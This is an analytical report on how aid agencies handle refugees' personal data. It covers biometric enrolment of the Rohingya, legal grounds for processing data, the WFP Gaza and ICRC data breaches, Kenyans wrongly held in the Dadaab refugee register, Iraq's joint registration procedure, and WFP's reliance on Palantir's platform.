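Some 300 to 400 Rohingya refugee families, many of whom had lived in the camps since the early 1990s, declined biometric enrollment. The Diplomat's *UNHCR Defends Biometric Enrollment Push for Rohingya Refugees* (2025) reports that they lost food rations and cooking fuel. They feared that their data would reach the authorities in Bangladesh or Myanmar, and said that they had never received proper consent forms in Bangla or Rohingya. Many refugees also disliked the new identity cards, which leave out the words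 "Rohingya" and "Arakan State", their home region. Refugees who objected only to the card still had to accept or refuse the card and the biometric scan together.

The families held a sit-in in March 2025, wrote to the authorities in April, and later complained to four UN special rapporteurs, who are independent human rights experts. UNHCR told the families in a letter dated 17 March 2025 that nobody could receive humanitarian assistance without biometric registration.

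UNHCR gave a fuller, less sweeping response to Biometric Update, saying it had provided clear information and individual counselling, and had reviewed objections for specific protection risks. It said that only people who had completed verification could receive food, but that shelter, health facilities, education for children and some other services remained open to everyone. People who had refused could still register at any time. UNHCR added that shrinking funds made safeguards against the diversion of aid especially important.

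Refugees dispute part of this, though not the loss of food. Mohammed Iqbal, from Kutupalong, told The Diplomat that clinics had turned people away when they showed their old documents. Both accounts could be true if UNHCR's policy was to keep clinics open and staff at the door did not follow it.

The best argument for UNHCR's position is fraud prevention. If people can refuse without losing aid, a person with two registrations will refuse too, and deduplication stops working. This is a serious objection to letting everyone opt out with no further checks, but a much weaker reason to stop feeding a few hundred families, many of whom had been in the same camps for about 30 years. Staff could have checked old records, visited the families' shelters or interviewed their neighbours. UNHCR described counselling these families, but not offering them another way to prove who they were. Cutting a family's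 ration because it refuses a scan is also hard to reconcile with the principle of helping according to need alone, since the family is still just as hungry.

### Legal grounds other than consent

An agency can justify using personal data on grounds other than consent. Marelli lists five: vital interests, public interest, the organisation's legitimate interest, a contract and a legal obligation. UNHCR's 2022 policy has a similar list, with the agency's mandate as a separate ground.

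Vital interests cover data needed to protect someone's life, health, dignity or security. The clearest case is an unconscious patient whose medical file a doctor needs to open. Fingerprinting people who queue for food is harder to justify this way. One argument for it is that double claims take food from people who will otherwise go without, so preventing them protects lives. Marelli presents the counterargument that an agency can distribute aid without biometrics, which mainly serve its own need to work efficiently. The counterargument seems stronger wherever a card or a list would be enough. Marelli adds that vital interests will most likely not be a valid ground if the agency plans to keep the data for the rest of a person's life.

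According to CartONG's *Legal bases for Data processing*, an organisation cannot invoke vital interests to process health data or other specially protected categories if the person is able to consent, even if that person refuses. European law treats biometric data used for identification as one of those categories. So if a healthy adult refuses biometric identification at a registration desk, the organisation cannot invoke vital interests to override the refusal.

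Public interest fits aid agencies better. It usually means that national or international law has given the organisation a humanitarian task and the organisation needs the data to carry it out. UNHCR's task comes from its UN General Assembly mandate. The data must be strictly necessary for the task, not just convenient.

Organisations can also treat efficiency and fraud prevention as part of their legitimate interest. Marelli questions whether that interest can ever outweigh people's rights when the data are biometric, and calls for a careful impact assessment before any organisation relies on legitimate interest.

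UNHCR's 2018 guidance uses registration as an example of data processing that can be based on either the refugee's consent or UNHCR's mandate, the latter when registration is required for protection and aid. The "data controller", usually UNHCR's representative in the country, chooses between them. If the basis is consent, UNHCR should not process the data of a refugee who refuses, but if it is the mandate, UNHCR can continue and must take more responsibility for weighing the risks.

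UNHCR's *Privacy Notice* for refugees in Bangladesh gives the agency's mandate as the basis for processing their data and also cites public order, security and a 2025 Bangladeshi ordinance. UNHCR's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Continuous Registration Exercise* describes routine updates, such as adding a baby or replacing a card, as voluntary, but a verification exercise like the one in 2023 is mandatory for the whole refugee population.

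### Better protection, or no question at all?

There is a good case for dropping consent as the basis for food registration. If a refugee cannot refuse, their signature protects the agency more than it protects them, because it makes them appear to have accepted the risk. Relying on a mandate at least leaves responsibility for that risk with the organisation that designed the system. The organisation still has to tell people what it is doing and collect no more data than it needs.

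The current rule on sharing data with Myanmar is also stricter than the tick box. UNHCR now promises that neither it nor Bangladesh will share a refugee's biographical data with Myanmar unless UNHCR judges that conditions allow return and the person has made an informed decision to go. If both keep to this, an officer ticking the wrong box will not be enough to send someone's data to Myanmar.

But the same mandate allows uses that refugees have not agreed to. UNHCR's *Frequently Asked Questions on Improved Data Processing Modalities* describes an arrangement for 2026 under which at least seven Bangladeshi bodies get access to refugees' data through a new government database. They include the home ministry, the passport department, the Election Commission and the telecoms regulator. The stated aims include camp security, keeping incorrect entries off the voter rolls and stopping the irregular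 use of citizenship documents. Refugees "do not need to take any extra steps", so in practice nobody will ask for their consent.

Refugees may gain from this because Bangladesh plans to let them buy SIM cards legally. UNHCR says the authorities will see no new categories of data and have promised not to pass any data to Myanmar. The government has also connected the Rohingya database to its national identity server, which automatically compares fingerprints, according to Prothom Alo's *Bangladeshi Mizanur faces passport complications after registering at refugee camp for relief*. This can catch refugees seeking Bangladeshi papers, but also poor Bangladeshis who once registered as refugees to get food. The newspaper found at least 420 Bangladeshi families in the refugee database.

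Marelli's chapter treats identification by authorities as incompatible with the humanitarian purpose for which an agency collected biometrics. By that standard, this is function creep for someone who gave fingerprints in 2018 to get a ration. UNHCR can reply that registration was always a joint exercise with the government and that it has published the change. But in the Rohingya-language version of UNHCR's *Privacy Notice*, the paragraph explaining how UNHCR and Bangladesh came to hold the data jointly is in English, which is little help to people who cannot read English.

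Relying on an agency's mandate instead of consent is therefore more honest for food registration, but it protects people only if somebody other than the agency can test whether a particular use of their data is necessary. It doesn't justify dropping consent for uses unrelated to food, such as sharing refugees' data with Myanmar. A refugee could have refused that and still received food, without making the distribution any less accurate. Consent could have worked there if staff had asked for it clearly and separately.

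### The right to object

When an agency relies on its mandate, the refugee's main protection is the right to object. At UNHCR, an objection needs "legitimate grounds" relating to the person's particular situation. An asylum-seeker might ask UNHCR to withhold their file from the host government because an official there has threatened their family. If UNHCR accepts the objection, it can remove the data from shared systems or restrict who sees them.

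UNHCR's 2022 policy also allows it to refuse a request that is manifestly unfounded or obstructive, or when refusal is a necessary and proportionate way to protect other interests, including its own "overriding operational needs". A dissatisfied refugee can complain and then ask for a review by a committee that includes at least one outsider, but the High Commissioner makes the final decision. UN immunity generally keeps such disputes out of national courts.

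The requirement for a *particular* situation is a problem when a whole community shares the same fear. In Bangladesh, UNHCR's review found that the refusing families had no grounds to be treated differently from others in the camps. That may be correct under the rule, but if everyone in a camp has reason to fear that the data will reach Myanmar, nobody's situation is particular. The rule therefore gives less protection as a danger becomes more widespread.

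People who object can also lose aid. UNHCR tells refugees in Bangladesh that objecting may in some circumstances lead to deregistration and the end of protection and assistance, because joint registration requires some of the data. UNHCR is candid about this risk, but refugees who read the warning have good reason not to test it by objecting.

### What a real opt-out would need

The ICRC has gone further than UNHCR. Under its biometrics policy (ICRC, 2019), it must not make biometric data a condition of receiving a service, and staff must still serve people who object to giving it. The ICRC's legal grounds for using biometrics are public interest and its own legitimate interest, not consent, so an agency can let people refuse without using consent as its legal ground.

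For aid distribution, the ICRC allows biometric data to be stored only on something the recipient keeps, such as a card, and holds no biometric database of its own. Staff can check that a card belongs to the person presenting it, but they cannot use biometrics to find people who have registered twice. The ICRC accepts this limitation. UNHCR would find it harder to accept, since it keeps the population register that other agencies use. The ICRC's policy does not show how often people object or whether field staff honour their objections.

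An opt-out at UNHCR's scale would have to give people who refuse the same ration on the same day, without a much longer queue. This is feasible in principle, since WFP already serves host communities in Chad using cards without biometrics. Staff could give those who refuse a photo card and check their households by interview or visit. This would be manageable for 400 families but expensive for 400,000, and it would miss some double registrations. An agency could reasonably decide how much fraud to tolerate, provided it measures the fraud first.

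Officers would also have to ask about registration, biometrics and each kind of data sharing separately, in the refugee's language, with "no" as the default for anything not needed to deliver aid. They would have to explain the risks and say that the ration does not depend on the answer. Human Rights Watch wants UNHCR to handle repatriation data in a separate exercise, ideally with a strict barrier in the database. It also wants UNHCR to tell people, when they first consent, how they can withdraw. Withdrawal would need to bind every organisation that holds a copy of the data, which is one reason to make few copies.

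UNHCR cannot offer all of this alone. Bangladesh is responsible for registering people on its territory, and many governments give their own citizens little choice about being fingerprinted. If a host government insists on biometrics, an agency may have to choose between running a system with no opt-out and losing its role in registration. If UNHCR withdraws, refugees may end up in a database run only by the government, with fewer safeguards. That risk can justify taking part in a compulsory register, but it is not a reason to withhold food from people who stay out of it.

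## How have humanitarian records leaked or reached governments?

Intruders broke into Red Cross records on more than 515,000 people in 2021 and into WFP records on about 600,000 households in Gaza in 2026. Nobody has shown publicly that either intrusion led to harm. The best-proven harm happened without a break-in, in Kenya, where officials refused national identity cards to Kenyan citizens because they were in the refugee register.

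Exposure means that someone who should not see the data can see them. Misuse is what that person then does with them, and injury is the effect on somebody's life. An agency can often establish exposure from its own server records, but misuse is much harder to establish. A man stopped at a checkpoint, for example, will rarely find out how the soldiers got his name, so an agency's statement that it knows of no misuse is weak reassurance. A government can also injure people with data it obtained lawfully.

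### The Gaza breach of May 2026

Displaced people in Gaza sign up for WFP food and cash through an online portal, the Self-Registration Application, which has registered more than two million people. They give their ID number, date of birth, phone number and marital status, their relatives' names and ID numbers, and details of any pregnancy or disability. They also report where they are living, how often they have moved since 7 October 2023 and when they last moved. These details come from Access Now's *Surveilled, targeted, and now hacked*, a joint letter from 12 organisations and four academics. WFP urges people to update their entries every time they move, so the register also records much of the population's movements.

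The breach happened on 14 May 2026. On 31 May, 17 days later, WFP told users on Telegram that "unauthorized parties" had accessed their data. According to Antoniuk's *UN food agency investigates breach exposing data of Gaza aid recipients*, the data included names, ID numbers, phone numbers and location details such as neighbourhood. That list does not include health or marital status, though the letter's signatories say the full extent of the breach remains unknown.

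A WFP spokesperson gave the press a figure of about 600,000 households. At four people per household, that would be 2.4 million people, so the intruders probably had access to most or all of the register. The Palestinian digital-rights group 7amleh writes in *The World Food Programme Must Ensure the Protection of the Palestinian Data* (2026) that WFP itself thinks this may be the largest known breach of its kind.

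The spokesperson also said that WFP "took immediate action to shut down the platform", contain the intrusion and strengthen security. But WFP only told users on 2 June, 19 days after the breach, that it had temporarily disabled the app. It may have closed the app in May and reopened it, or closed it once and been slow to say so. If WFP did act immediately, it knew about the intrusion for most of the 17 days in which people in Gaza had no warning. An agency has some reason to fix a weakness before announcing it, but by sending a message earlier, WFP could have warned people to distrust a caller who knew their ID number and claimed to be from WFP.

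WFP said it was unaware of any "misuse or exploitation" of the data. The signatories do not accept this as an assessment of the danger. They accuse Israel's military of using AI systems and mass surveillance data to target civilians in Gaza, and argue that such targeting uses the kind of information in the exposed records. Their argument about risk is serious in a war zone, but it isn't evidence that any army has these records. Although the exposure is proven, there is no proof that the data has been misused or that anyone has been injured as a result. In early June, WFP had not publicly identified the intruders or explained how they got in, and it was unclear whether any of the data had leaked further.

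The signatories want an independent investigation with an exact count of the people affected. They also want WFP to keep the app offline until it has assessed the risks in Gaza and can show that it has dealt with them. More generally, they ask agencies to justify each item of data by recipients' interests rather than donors' demands, to commission independent security audits, and to limit how long they keep data. They add that none of this should halt or delay aid.

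That last condition is hard to reconcile with keeping the app offline. WFP says it reaches about 1.6 million people in Gaza each month, and that the app helps it find the households in greatest hardship, including those headed by women. Without the app, WFP would have to find those households some other way, perhaps by sending staff through a war zone to fill in forms. The signatories' question about whether an "online-first" system was ever worth the risk is fair, but answering it would require comparing the app with that alternative.

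The breach shows how digital registration concentrates risk. Someone who gets into a central register may get the records of nearly everyone, whereas a paper list stolen from a distribution point covers only one neighbourhood. The breach is not evidence that commercial AI is unsafe, because the application was WFP's own system and neither WFP nor its critics have described the breach as involving biometrics or an AI product. But a chatbot or matching system connected to such a register would give an intruder another possible way in.

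### The Red Cross intrusion of 2021

The Red Cross and Red Crescent's Restoring Family Links service looks for people who have gone missing in wars, disasters and migration, and holds records on them, their relatives and detainees. The ICRC (2022) has published a much fuller account of the intrusion into these records than WFP had given by early June 2026 of the one it suffered.

On 9 November 2021, the attackers exploited a critical flaw in an authentication module, the software that checks who is logging in. The business-software company Zoho made the module, according to SC Media's *Red Cross reveals actors exploited unpatched Zoho security flaw in January breach*. The ICRC installs tens of thousands of software fixes a year but admits it did not install this one in time. Flaws of this type let an attacker plant a small program that accepts commands over the web, and then steal administrators'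 passwords. Once inside, the attackers disguised themselves as legitimate users or administrators. The ICRC had encrypted the data, but a system has to decrypt records for authorised users, and the attackers now looked like them.

The ICRC calls the attack sophisticated and targeted. It says the attackers wrote code that would run only on these servers, identifying them by a unique hardware address, and that its anti-malware software blocked some of their files but missed most. The ICRC discovered the intrusion only when it installed more advanced monitoring as part of a planned upgrade. But it also accepts that its own process for managing security flaws failed.

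The ICRC confirmed the breach on 18 January 2022, 70 days after the attackers got in, and announced it the next day. The data came from at least 60 national societies, according to the ICRC's *Sophisticated cyber-attack targets Red Cross Red Crescent data on 500,000 people* (2022). Counting from the break-in, the ICRC took longer than WFP to warn the public, but it seems to have been much quicker once it knew. Telling individuals took months and was still under way in June 2022. Staff assessed the risk in each case, then used phone calls, hotlines and letters, and sometimes travelled to remote communities. A Telegram message is quicker, but it does not reach people without a phone or internet connection.

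The ICRC presumes that the attackers copied the data. As of June 2022, it knew of no publication or sale of the data, had received no ransom demand and would not speculate about who was responsible. The attack caused at least some disruption to systems that families depend on to look for relatives. The ICRC took the servers offline and relaunched the service only after outside specialists had tested it. As in Gaza, nobody has established that the records were misused or that anyone was harmed as a result.

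This breach involved commercial products, though not AI. The flaw was in commercial software, and the servers belonged to a Swiss company that the ICRC contracts to store data. An agency that buys a product also takes on the job of installing every urgent fix for as long as it uses it.

### The partners who hold the lists

Much of the data is kept outside well-guarded servers. In 2021, WFP had contracts with 977 NGOs, which reached 105 million people and regularly handled their personal details. In an internal audit covering January 2021 to March 2022, WFP (2023) tested 16 of these partners and rated the arrangements "major improvement needed".

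Two-thirds of the partners did not encrypt recipients' data. They mostly transferred it without a secure system, sometimes by unencrypted email, and some of it was stored on personal devices. Four in ten had no antivirus software or similar protection, and more than half had no rules for deleting data they no longer needed. Some had repurposed survey tools to handle recipients' records, and nobody had assessed whether those tools were secure enough.

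Several partners told the auditors that they had lost equipment or had it stolen during the period. They treated these incidents as missing property, did not consider whose data might be on the devices, and did not tell WFP. Half the partners had no procedure for a data breach. Public lists of humanitarian breaches therefore almost certainly leave out many small ones. WFP and the ICRC can announce an intrusion into a central server because someone was monitoring it, but if a laptop containing a ration list disappears from a district office, the people on the list may never hear about it.

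The auditors also found that WFP did not regularly monitor whether partners followed the data-protection terms in their contracts, and none of the due-diligence reports they examined covered data protection. Only four of the nine WFP country offices in the sample had carried out impact assessments. Offices decided whether to do one based on whether they had the money and skilled staff, and did not always consider how complex the data handling was.

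The auditors sampled only 16 of 977 partners and measured them against international standards that neither WFP nor the partners had undertaken to meet. International NGOs did better than local ones. The auditors were looking for weak controls, and they did not report any misuse of the data or harm to recipients. WFP's management agreed to make improvements, with deadlines in March and June 2024. Still, the weaknesses were basic, and better protection for a server in Rome would not fix them.

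### Kenyans in the refugee register

In north-eastern Kenya, some citizens living near the Dadaab refugee camps registered themselves or their children as refugees to get food and medical care during droughts. When the children grew up and applied for national identity cards, officials refused. This account comes mainly from the High Court of Kenya's *Haki na Sheria Initiative & 3 others v Attorney General* (2025), a case that a local rights group brought with three of the people affected.

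Sahal Abdi Amin, one of the petitioners, was eight when his uncle registered him at Hagadera camp in 2003. His father took him home four years later to start school. After secondary school he applied for an identity card, and officials refused. A vetting committee cleared him as a Kenyan in August 2020, but his name was still in the refugee database when the court ruled in January 2025. Another petitioner, Deka Muktar Gure, was a divorced mother who had registered herself out of desperation. She said she had not understood that she could lose her nationality by registering.

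The petitioners said that committees had cleared 14,762 people in Garissa County and more than 4,500 in Wajir, but the government had not removed them from the database. Astariko (2025) reports in *State given 60 days to deregister Kenyans from refugee database* that more than 40,000 Kenyans had been registered as refugees, most of them when young. Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that the problem left tens of thousands of Kenyan Somalis stateless in practice, unable to open a bank account, get a driving licence or receive government benefits.

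The government's lawyers replied that the petitioners had brought this on themselves by lying, and that officials needed time to make sure only citizens got cards. The judge agreed that people had lied but attributed it to the state's failure to provide food, water and health care. The judge added that the agencies that registered them should have checked more carefully who was a refugee, and held that a citizen by birth does not lose citizenship by claiming rations under a false status.

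The court gave the government 60 days to remove everyone the committees had already cleared and to issue identity documents to Amin and Gure. It also ordered the government to restart vetting for the others and report on progress after six months, but declined to declare people citizens before vetting.

The harm is proven, at least for the petitioners the court named, and it resulted from function creep. Parents gave their children's details to get food, and the state later used the resulting register to decide who was Kenyan. Better matching would not have helped, because these people really had registered as refugees, and officials drew the wrong conclusion from that. Officials may well have found the entries by comparing fingerprints, but the judge made no finding on this.

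In Kenya, people listed in a refugee register did not get identity cards even after they produced birth certificates and their parents' papers. A government may reasonably consult such a register when someone applies for a card, and an entry is a good reason to ask for those papers. Vetting of the people listed began in 2015 and resumed in 2019, but the government gave the court no explanation for why it had not removed those it cleared from the register.

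The ruling does not settle whether UNHCR did anything wrong. The petitioners argued that UNHCR had collected their data without informed consent and handed registration to the government without an impact assessment. UNHCR took no part in the case. The judge compared UNHCR and Kenya's refugee department to "twin brothers or sisters" who share information for policy and planning. He or she rejected the claim because the petitioners had not proved a specific breach, and excluded an expert report from the campaign group Privacy International because they had not asked permission to file it. A better-prepared case might have ended differently on this point.

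### Iraq's new registration procedure

Since 26 April 2026, asylum-seekers registering for the first time in central and southern Iraq, Kirkuk and Ninewa have had to register with both UNHCR and a committee of the Interior Ministry. Biometric Update overstated the change when it announced in 2026 that Iraq "takes over" refugee registration from UNHCR.

UNHCR explains the steps on its help page. The agency registers the family, gives them a slip with an appointment date, and passes basic information about them to the committee. The committee then interviews them about why they fled, takes a photograph, fingerprints and an iris scan, and runs a security check. Only the committee issues an identity document, so new applicants no longer get a UNHCR certificate. UNHCR does not describe any transfer of the biometric records it already holds. The new procedure does not cover the Kurdistan Region,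 where about 81% of Iraq's roughly 350,000 refugees and asylum-seekers live, according to UNHCR's *Iraq Monthly Update* (2026).

A good argument for the change is that a government card is more useful at an Iraqi checkpoint, school or clinic than a UN certificate, and too few people had one. Even after the ministry issued 8,839 cards in 2025, only 35% of the people registered with UNHCR in these governorates were covered, according to UNHCR's *Annual Results Report 2025 Iraq* (2026). In April 2026 alone, UNHCR's legal work helped free 252 people from immigration detention and prevent 115 deportations. Some of those people might have avoided arrest if they had held a government card.

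But the same ministry now holds applicants' iris scans, addresses and reasons for fleeing, and checks each application against residence records. UNHCR tells applicants that their data will never go to their country of origin and that only officials who need the data will see them. Nobody outside the government can easily check either promise. People also have little freedom to stay out. If someone misses the appointment without a valid reason and neither body can reach them, UNHCR closes their case as well, and they may face detention and deportation.

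This procedure differs from Bangladesh's transfer of Rohingya data to Myanmar because it sends information to the host state and UNHCR has told applicants about it in advance. The disclosure is deliberate, and the published accounts report no misuse or injury. But the procedure is only months old, and in Kenya the damage appeared when children who had registered in the camps reached adulthood.

### Limiting the damage

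**Collecting less data** would have been the most effective safeguard in Gaza. WFP needs to know roughly where people are to plan deliveries, but it could store their district instead of their neighbourhood and overwrite the old location each time they move. It could also replace each ID number with a scrambled code. The same number always produces the same code, so staff could still spot double registrations. But Palestinian ID numbers have only nine digits, so a computer could quickly scramble all billion possibilities and find the match. To prevent this, WFP would have to mix a secret key into the calculation and keep that key on a different machine.

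Deletion dates suit some records much better than others. If Kenya's register had dropped people who stopped collecting rations, Amin's entry might have been deleted years before he applied for his card. The Red Cross cannot drop inactive records this way, because a family may search for a missing son for decades. Refugees may also need an old record to prove their status or their relationship to a child. In such cases, an agency can move inactive records to an archive that few people can open. When an agency does delete a record, every copy must be deleted too, which is difficult when more than half of the partners WFP audited had no deletion procedure.

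Separate databases limit how far an intruder can go. The ICRC says the 2021 attack did not affect its other servers because its systems were separated, though the one system the attackers entered held data from national societies in at least 60 countries. An agency can go further and keep names in one database and locations or health needs in another, linked by a random number. This helps only if the two databases have different administrators and passwords. Separation also protects people from governments. If the identity-card office had been unable to search the refugee register, it would not have refused Amin, but it would also have given cards to some non-citizens.

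Fingerprints can also stay on a card that the person holds, as the ICRC's biometrics policy requires for aid distribution. At enrolment, the scanner writes the fingerprint template to the card and erases its own copy. At the distribution point, a reader compares the person's finger with the template on the card, and the agency records only that the card was used to collect food. An intruder would find no fingerprints on the server and could get at most one person's template by stealing a card. The agency has to trust that its scanners erase their copies. If someone loses their card, staff need another way to confirm that person's identity.

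Storing biometrics only on people's cards would not have protected anyone in the Gaza breach, because the data known to have been exposed were names, numbers and locations. It would help most where an agency fears that a government will demand its fingerprint database, because the agency would have no such database to hand over. It would change little in Iraq, because the ministry takes its own scans.

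## What does an agency give up when it relies on one company's platform?

An agency can also expose its records by deliberately giving a supplier access to them, and it may then find the supplier hard to leave. The best-documented case is WFP's use of software from Palantir, an American data-analytics company that works for armed forces and intelligence agencies. WFP runs most of its supply chain on this software. WFP has reportedly renewed the arrangement for five more years, although a leaked internal audit is said to have found no clear plan for leaving. There is no public proof that Palantir or any of its clients has misused WFP's data.

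### From a free pilot to a five-year renewal

The relationship began with a pilot in 2017. The pilot application combined data on nutritional values, where food came from, delivery times and costs, according to Common Dreams (2019). A planner can use this data to see, for example, that lentils will arrive late and that beans would supply similar protein for less money. Privacy International's *World Food Programme signs Palantir to provide data analytics* reports that WFP said the pilot had saved it $30 million. That is less than half a percent of the $6.5 billion WFP received in contributions in 2025, but it would still buy a lot of food.

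In February 2019, WFP and Palantir announced a five-year partnership that the press valued at $45 million. Palantir was mostly giving its product away. Global Digital Justice Forum's *Drop Palantir* (2026), an open letter from campaigners, describes the agreement as "pro bono" and cites UN procurement data showing that WFP also bought $2.5 million of related support between 2017 and 2024. Palantir called its unpaid work with aid groups "Philanthropy Engineering", according to Overture Global.

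The main product of the partnership is DOTS, which WFP built on Foundry, Palantir's platform for joining data from separate systems. A purchase order may be in one database, a ship's arrival date in another and a warehouse's stock in a third. Once the platform connects them, a planner can see that a late ship will leave the warehouse empty in three weeks. WFP says the partnership played an "instrumental role" in delivering more aid to more people, including when the pandemic closed transport routes. The campaigners say DOTS now covers the large majority of WFP's logistics.

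Accounts differ on when WFP renewed its deal with Palantir. The open letter, written in September 2026, dates the renewal to July. But on 10 August, *UN moves to renew Palantir deal despite unresolved privacy, governance risks* (Kimery, 2026) described WFP as still preparing to renew. A day later, *Tell the UN World Food Programme* (2026), a petition by the campaign group Tech for Bad, said WFP would sign that month, based on an investigation by Jessica Le Masurier for France 24 and the news site PassBlue, published on 7 August. APC's *Drop Palantir* (2026), an introduction to the open letter posted in October, says only that WFP has "reportedly renewed".

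WFP may have decided in July and signed in August or later, but it has not published the contract. The original five-year agreement should have run out in early 2024, so an extension presumably covered the two years in between.

### What the auditors found

The campaigners quote a leaked audit by WFP's Inspector General, dated August 2025. They report that it rated the partnership's privacy and risk-management failures "high priority". They also report that it found that privacy concerns raised inside and outside WFP "have not been adequately addressed" since the partnership began, and that there was no "clearly defined exit strategy".

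The leaked document is probably the audit of data platforms that appears in WFP's *Annual report of the Inspector General* (2026). The auditors called for better governance of DOTS and agreed 13 actions with management, four of them high priority. Their overall rating was "some improvement needed", the second-best of four, which WFP uses when controls are "generally established and functioning well", according to its *Audit Reports*. If this is the same audit, "high priority" referred to particular problems, not the whole partnership.

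WFP had been warned before, which gives the finding about unaddressed concerns more weight. An internal audit covering January 2016 to mid-2019 (WFP, 2020) found no programme for checking suppliers' privacy and security practices and no complete list of the outside parties with access to WFP's systems. Technology staff did not always assess the security of proposed partnerships, and when they did, it was mostly after the fact. WFP approved the hiring of a data protection officer in July 2019, five months after it announced the Palantir deal. The audit concerned suppliers in general, so it shows how WFP was making such deals at the time but not what went wrong with the Palantir deal.

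The open letter also describes a 2020 legal audit that reportedly flagged contract language allowing Palantir to "utilise data for performance improvement". This could mean something harmless, such as engineers checking records of slow searches to make DOTS faster, or it could mean using WFP's logistics data to train products for other customers, as the campaigners fear. A contract can remove the ambiguity by naming the data and the purpose. For example, it could let Palantir use only timing records, and only to improve WFP's own installation. It is not public whether the new contract does this.

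Palantir could benefit even if no data left WFP. If its engineers learn to plan deliveries around flooded roads and roadblocks, they can use what they learned in a product for an army, even under a ban on reusing data.

### Do refugees' records reach the platform?

Jean-Martin Bauer, who directs food security and nutrition analysis at the World Food Programme (WFP), told a session of the UN Committee on World Food Security that "there's no beneficiary information transiting through that software". WFP repeated this in a letter to its staff, according to the Global Digital Justice Forum.

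Tech for Bad disputed this in June 2026, pointing out that WFP's own documents list DOTS among the key applications in the "ecosystem" of SCOPE, the platform that records who should receive aid. In the document it cites, a December 2025 audit of SCOPE's food-tracking function, WFP's auditors describe a connection to DOTS "for data reconciliation".

Reconciliation here means comparing the food that left the warehouse with the food people received. Suppose WFP sends 100 tonnes to a site and SCOPE records 6,400 rations of 15 kilograms each. That accounts for 96 tonnes, leaving four to investigate. The calculation needs only the number of rations, so SCOPE could send DOTS a total without any names. Tech for Bad has therefore shown that the systems are connected, but not that personal records pass between them. Privacy International's *World Food Programme expand Palantir partnership*, which discusses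 Tech for Bad's findings, says that the data include beneficiaries "in aggregate form", which fits WFP's account.

The distinction will be harder to maintain if WFP starts reconciling deliveries for each household, because that requires household records. Replacing names with codes would not make these records anonymous as long as SCOPE can match each code to a family. WFP could reconcile the deliveries inside SCOPE and send only the result to DOTS. It could also settle much of the current argument by publishing a list of the data fields the two systems exchange, which would reveal nothing about any refugee.

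### What totals can reveal

Removing names protects individuals better than it protects groups. Imagine two food distribution points, with a ration of 15 kilograms per person per month. These figures are invented:

| Site | Food sent in March | People fed | Food sent in April | People fed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 60 tonnes | 4,000 | 36 tonnes | 2,400 |
| South | 30 tonnes | 2,000 | 54 tonnes | 3,600 |

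Anyone who knows the ration size can divide the tonnage by it and see that about 1,600 people have probably moved from north to south. If only one road connects the sites, they also know which route people took. An armed group looking for a community that has fled could use this information even without names.

Totals can expose individuals too. Suppose a camp reports that 212 people receive a special ration for tuberculosis patients, and a second report, which leaves out the newest block, gives 209. Anyone who subtracts one from the other learns that three people in the new block are being treated for tuberculosis, and if only a few families live there, the neighbours can guess who. A rule against publishing any figure below ten would not prevent this, because both figures are well above ten.

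Such inferences can be wrong. The change in the first example might come from a blocked truck or a correction to the register. An army with satellites and phone intercepts may also learn little new from food deliveries. Still, the Global Digital Justice Forum is right that data on roads, obstacles and food stocks could help someone control civilians' access to food. The Forum acknowledges in its letter that there is "currently no proof that this has occurred".

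The usual ways to protect data, such as rounding figures, delaying them by a month or reporting by province, would make the platform less useful to WFP. A planner trying to stop a warehouse running out needs exact figures for that warehouse today. Rounding to the nearest hundred would hide the three tuberculosis patients but not the 1,600 people on the move. WFP can protect the data better by limiting who sees the exact figures, including among the supplier's engineers, and logging every time someone opens them.

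### How an agency becomes dependent

An agency usually becomes dependent on a platform after accepting a good offer. If it takes a free product without a tender, it does not find out what other companies would have charged, and it gets used to a service it has not budgeted for. WFP spent $2.5 million on support for a partnership reported to be worth $45 million.

The supplier and the agency then adapt the product to the agency's work by connecting it to existing databases and writing rules for handling exceptions. Much of this is tedious. One system may list a distribution point by its village and another by a site number, and somebody has to establish that they are the same place. WFP's auditors found when they examined SCOPE that mismatched locations hindered food tracking even between systems that WFP controls. If the agency moves to another platform, staff may have to repeat the matching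 they did in the supplier's.

Staff forget the old system as they learn the new one. Planners stop keeping their own spreadsheets, and the people who remember how to run a supply chain without the platform retire or lose their jobs. WFP reports that its headquarters shrank from 4,329 people in 2024 to 3,424 in March 2026. According to the open letter, Palantir's business model depends on customers needing its engineers to keep systems running. An agency that has lost a fifth of its headquarters staff would struggle to replace those engineers.

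Data formats also make switching harder. An agency that owns every record and can download them all as plain tables may still lose the links between tables, the rules that flag late shipments and the settings that control who sees what. Palantir markets Foundry as "interoperable and modular" and says customers can keep their existing software without lengthy migrations. These claims point to a real advantage when an agency adopts the platform, but they are much weaker evidence that it could easily move what it builds there to a competitor.

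Relying on one platform gives its supplier bargaining power. Suppose switching to a rival would cost an agency $12 million for new connections, retraining and several months of running two systems at once. Spread over a five-year contract, that is $2.4 million a year. The present supplier could charge up to that much more each year than an equally good rival before switching became cheaper. It could also ask for other concessions, such as broader rights to use the data.

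A government can also interrupt the service. France's domestic intelligence agency decided in June 2026 to stop using Palantir, a week after Washington cut non-American users off from a powerful AI model made by Anthropic, according to AFP's *French spies drop AI giant Palantir over US overreliance fears* (2026). Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said France could not accept "new strategic dependencies in the digital sphere". SOFX's *France Cuts DGSI's Palantir Contract Six Months After Renewal, Selects ChapsVision* (2026) reports that the agency had renewed its contract only six months earlier and chose ChapsVision as its new supplier. So customers can decide to leave Palantir, even soon after renewing. But France announced €655 million of public investment in its own AI on the same day, and WFP has no such money to spend on alternatives.

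An exit plan would reduce this dependence without requiring WFP to leave the platform. WFP would regularly export its data in an open format, along with the links and rules that make the data usable, and store the copy outside the supplier's control. Once a year, staff would try to run one country's deliveries from that copy for a few days, so that they could find anything missing from the export before WFP needed it. The contract would give WFP ownership of the custom work, require the supplier to help with a handover, and set a date by which the supplier must delete its copies of the data.

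WFP is preparing to lead a reform of supply chains across the UN, according to APC, so other agencies could come to depend on a platform they did not choose. Privacy International reports a warning from Tech for Bad that WFP's partner organisations may have their data put into Foundry without their informed consent.

### When the supplier also serves armed forces

Palantir's other customers would be a problem for WFP even if the data were secure. According to the open letter, the largest include the US military, intelligence agencies and immigration enforcement. Palantir also formed a strategic partnership with Israel's defence ministry in January 2024. In 2025 it won a $30 million contract from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) to pilot a system that tracks people who agree to leave the country and helps ICE decide whom to pursue, Fortune (2025) reports. Asked about ICE separating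 families, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, replied, "Of course I don't like that, right? No one likes that." Current and former employees have objected to the company's work for ICE and Israel.

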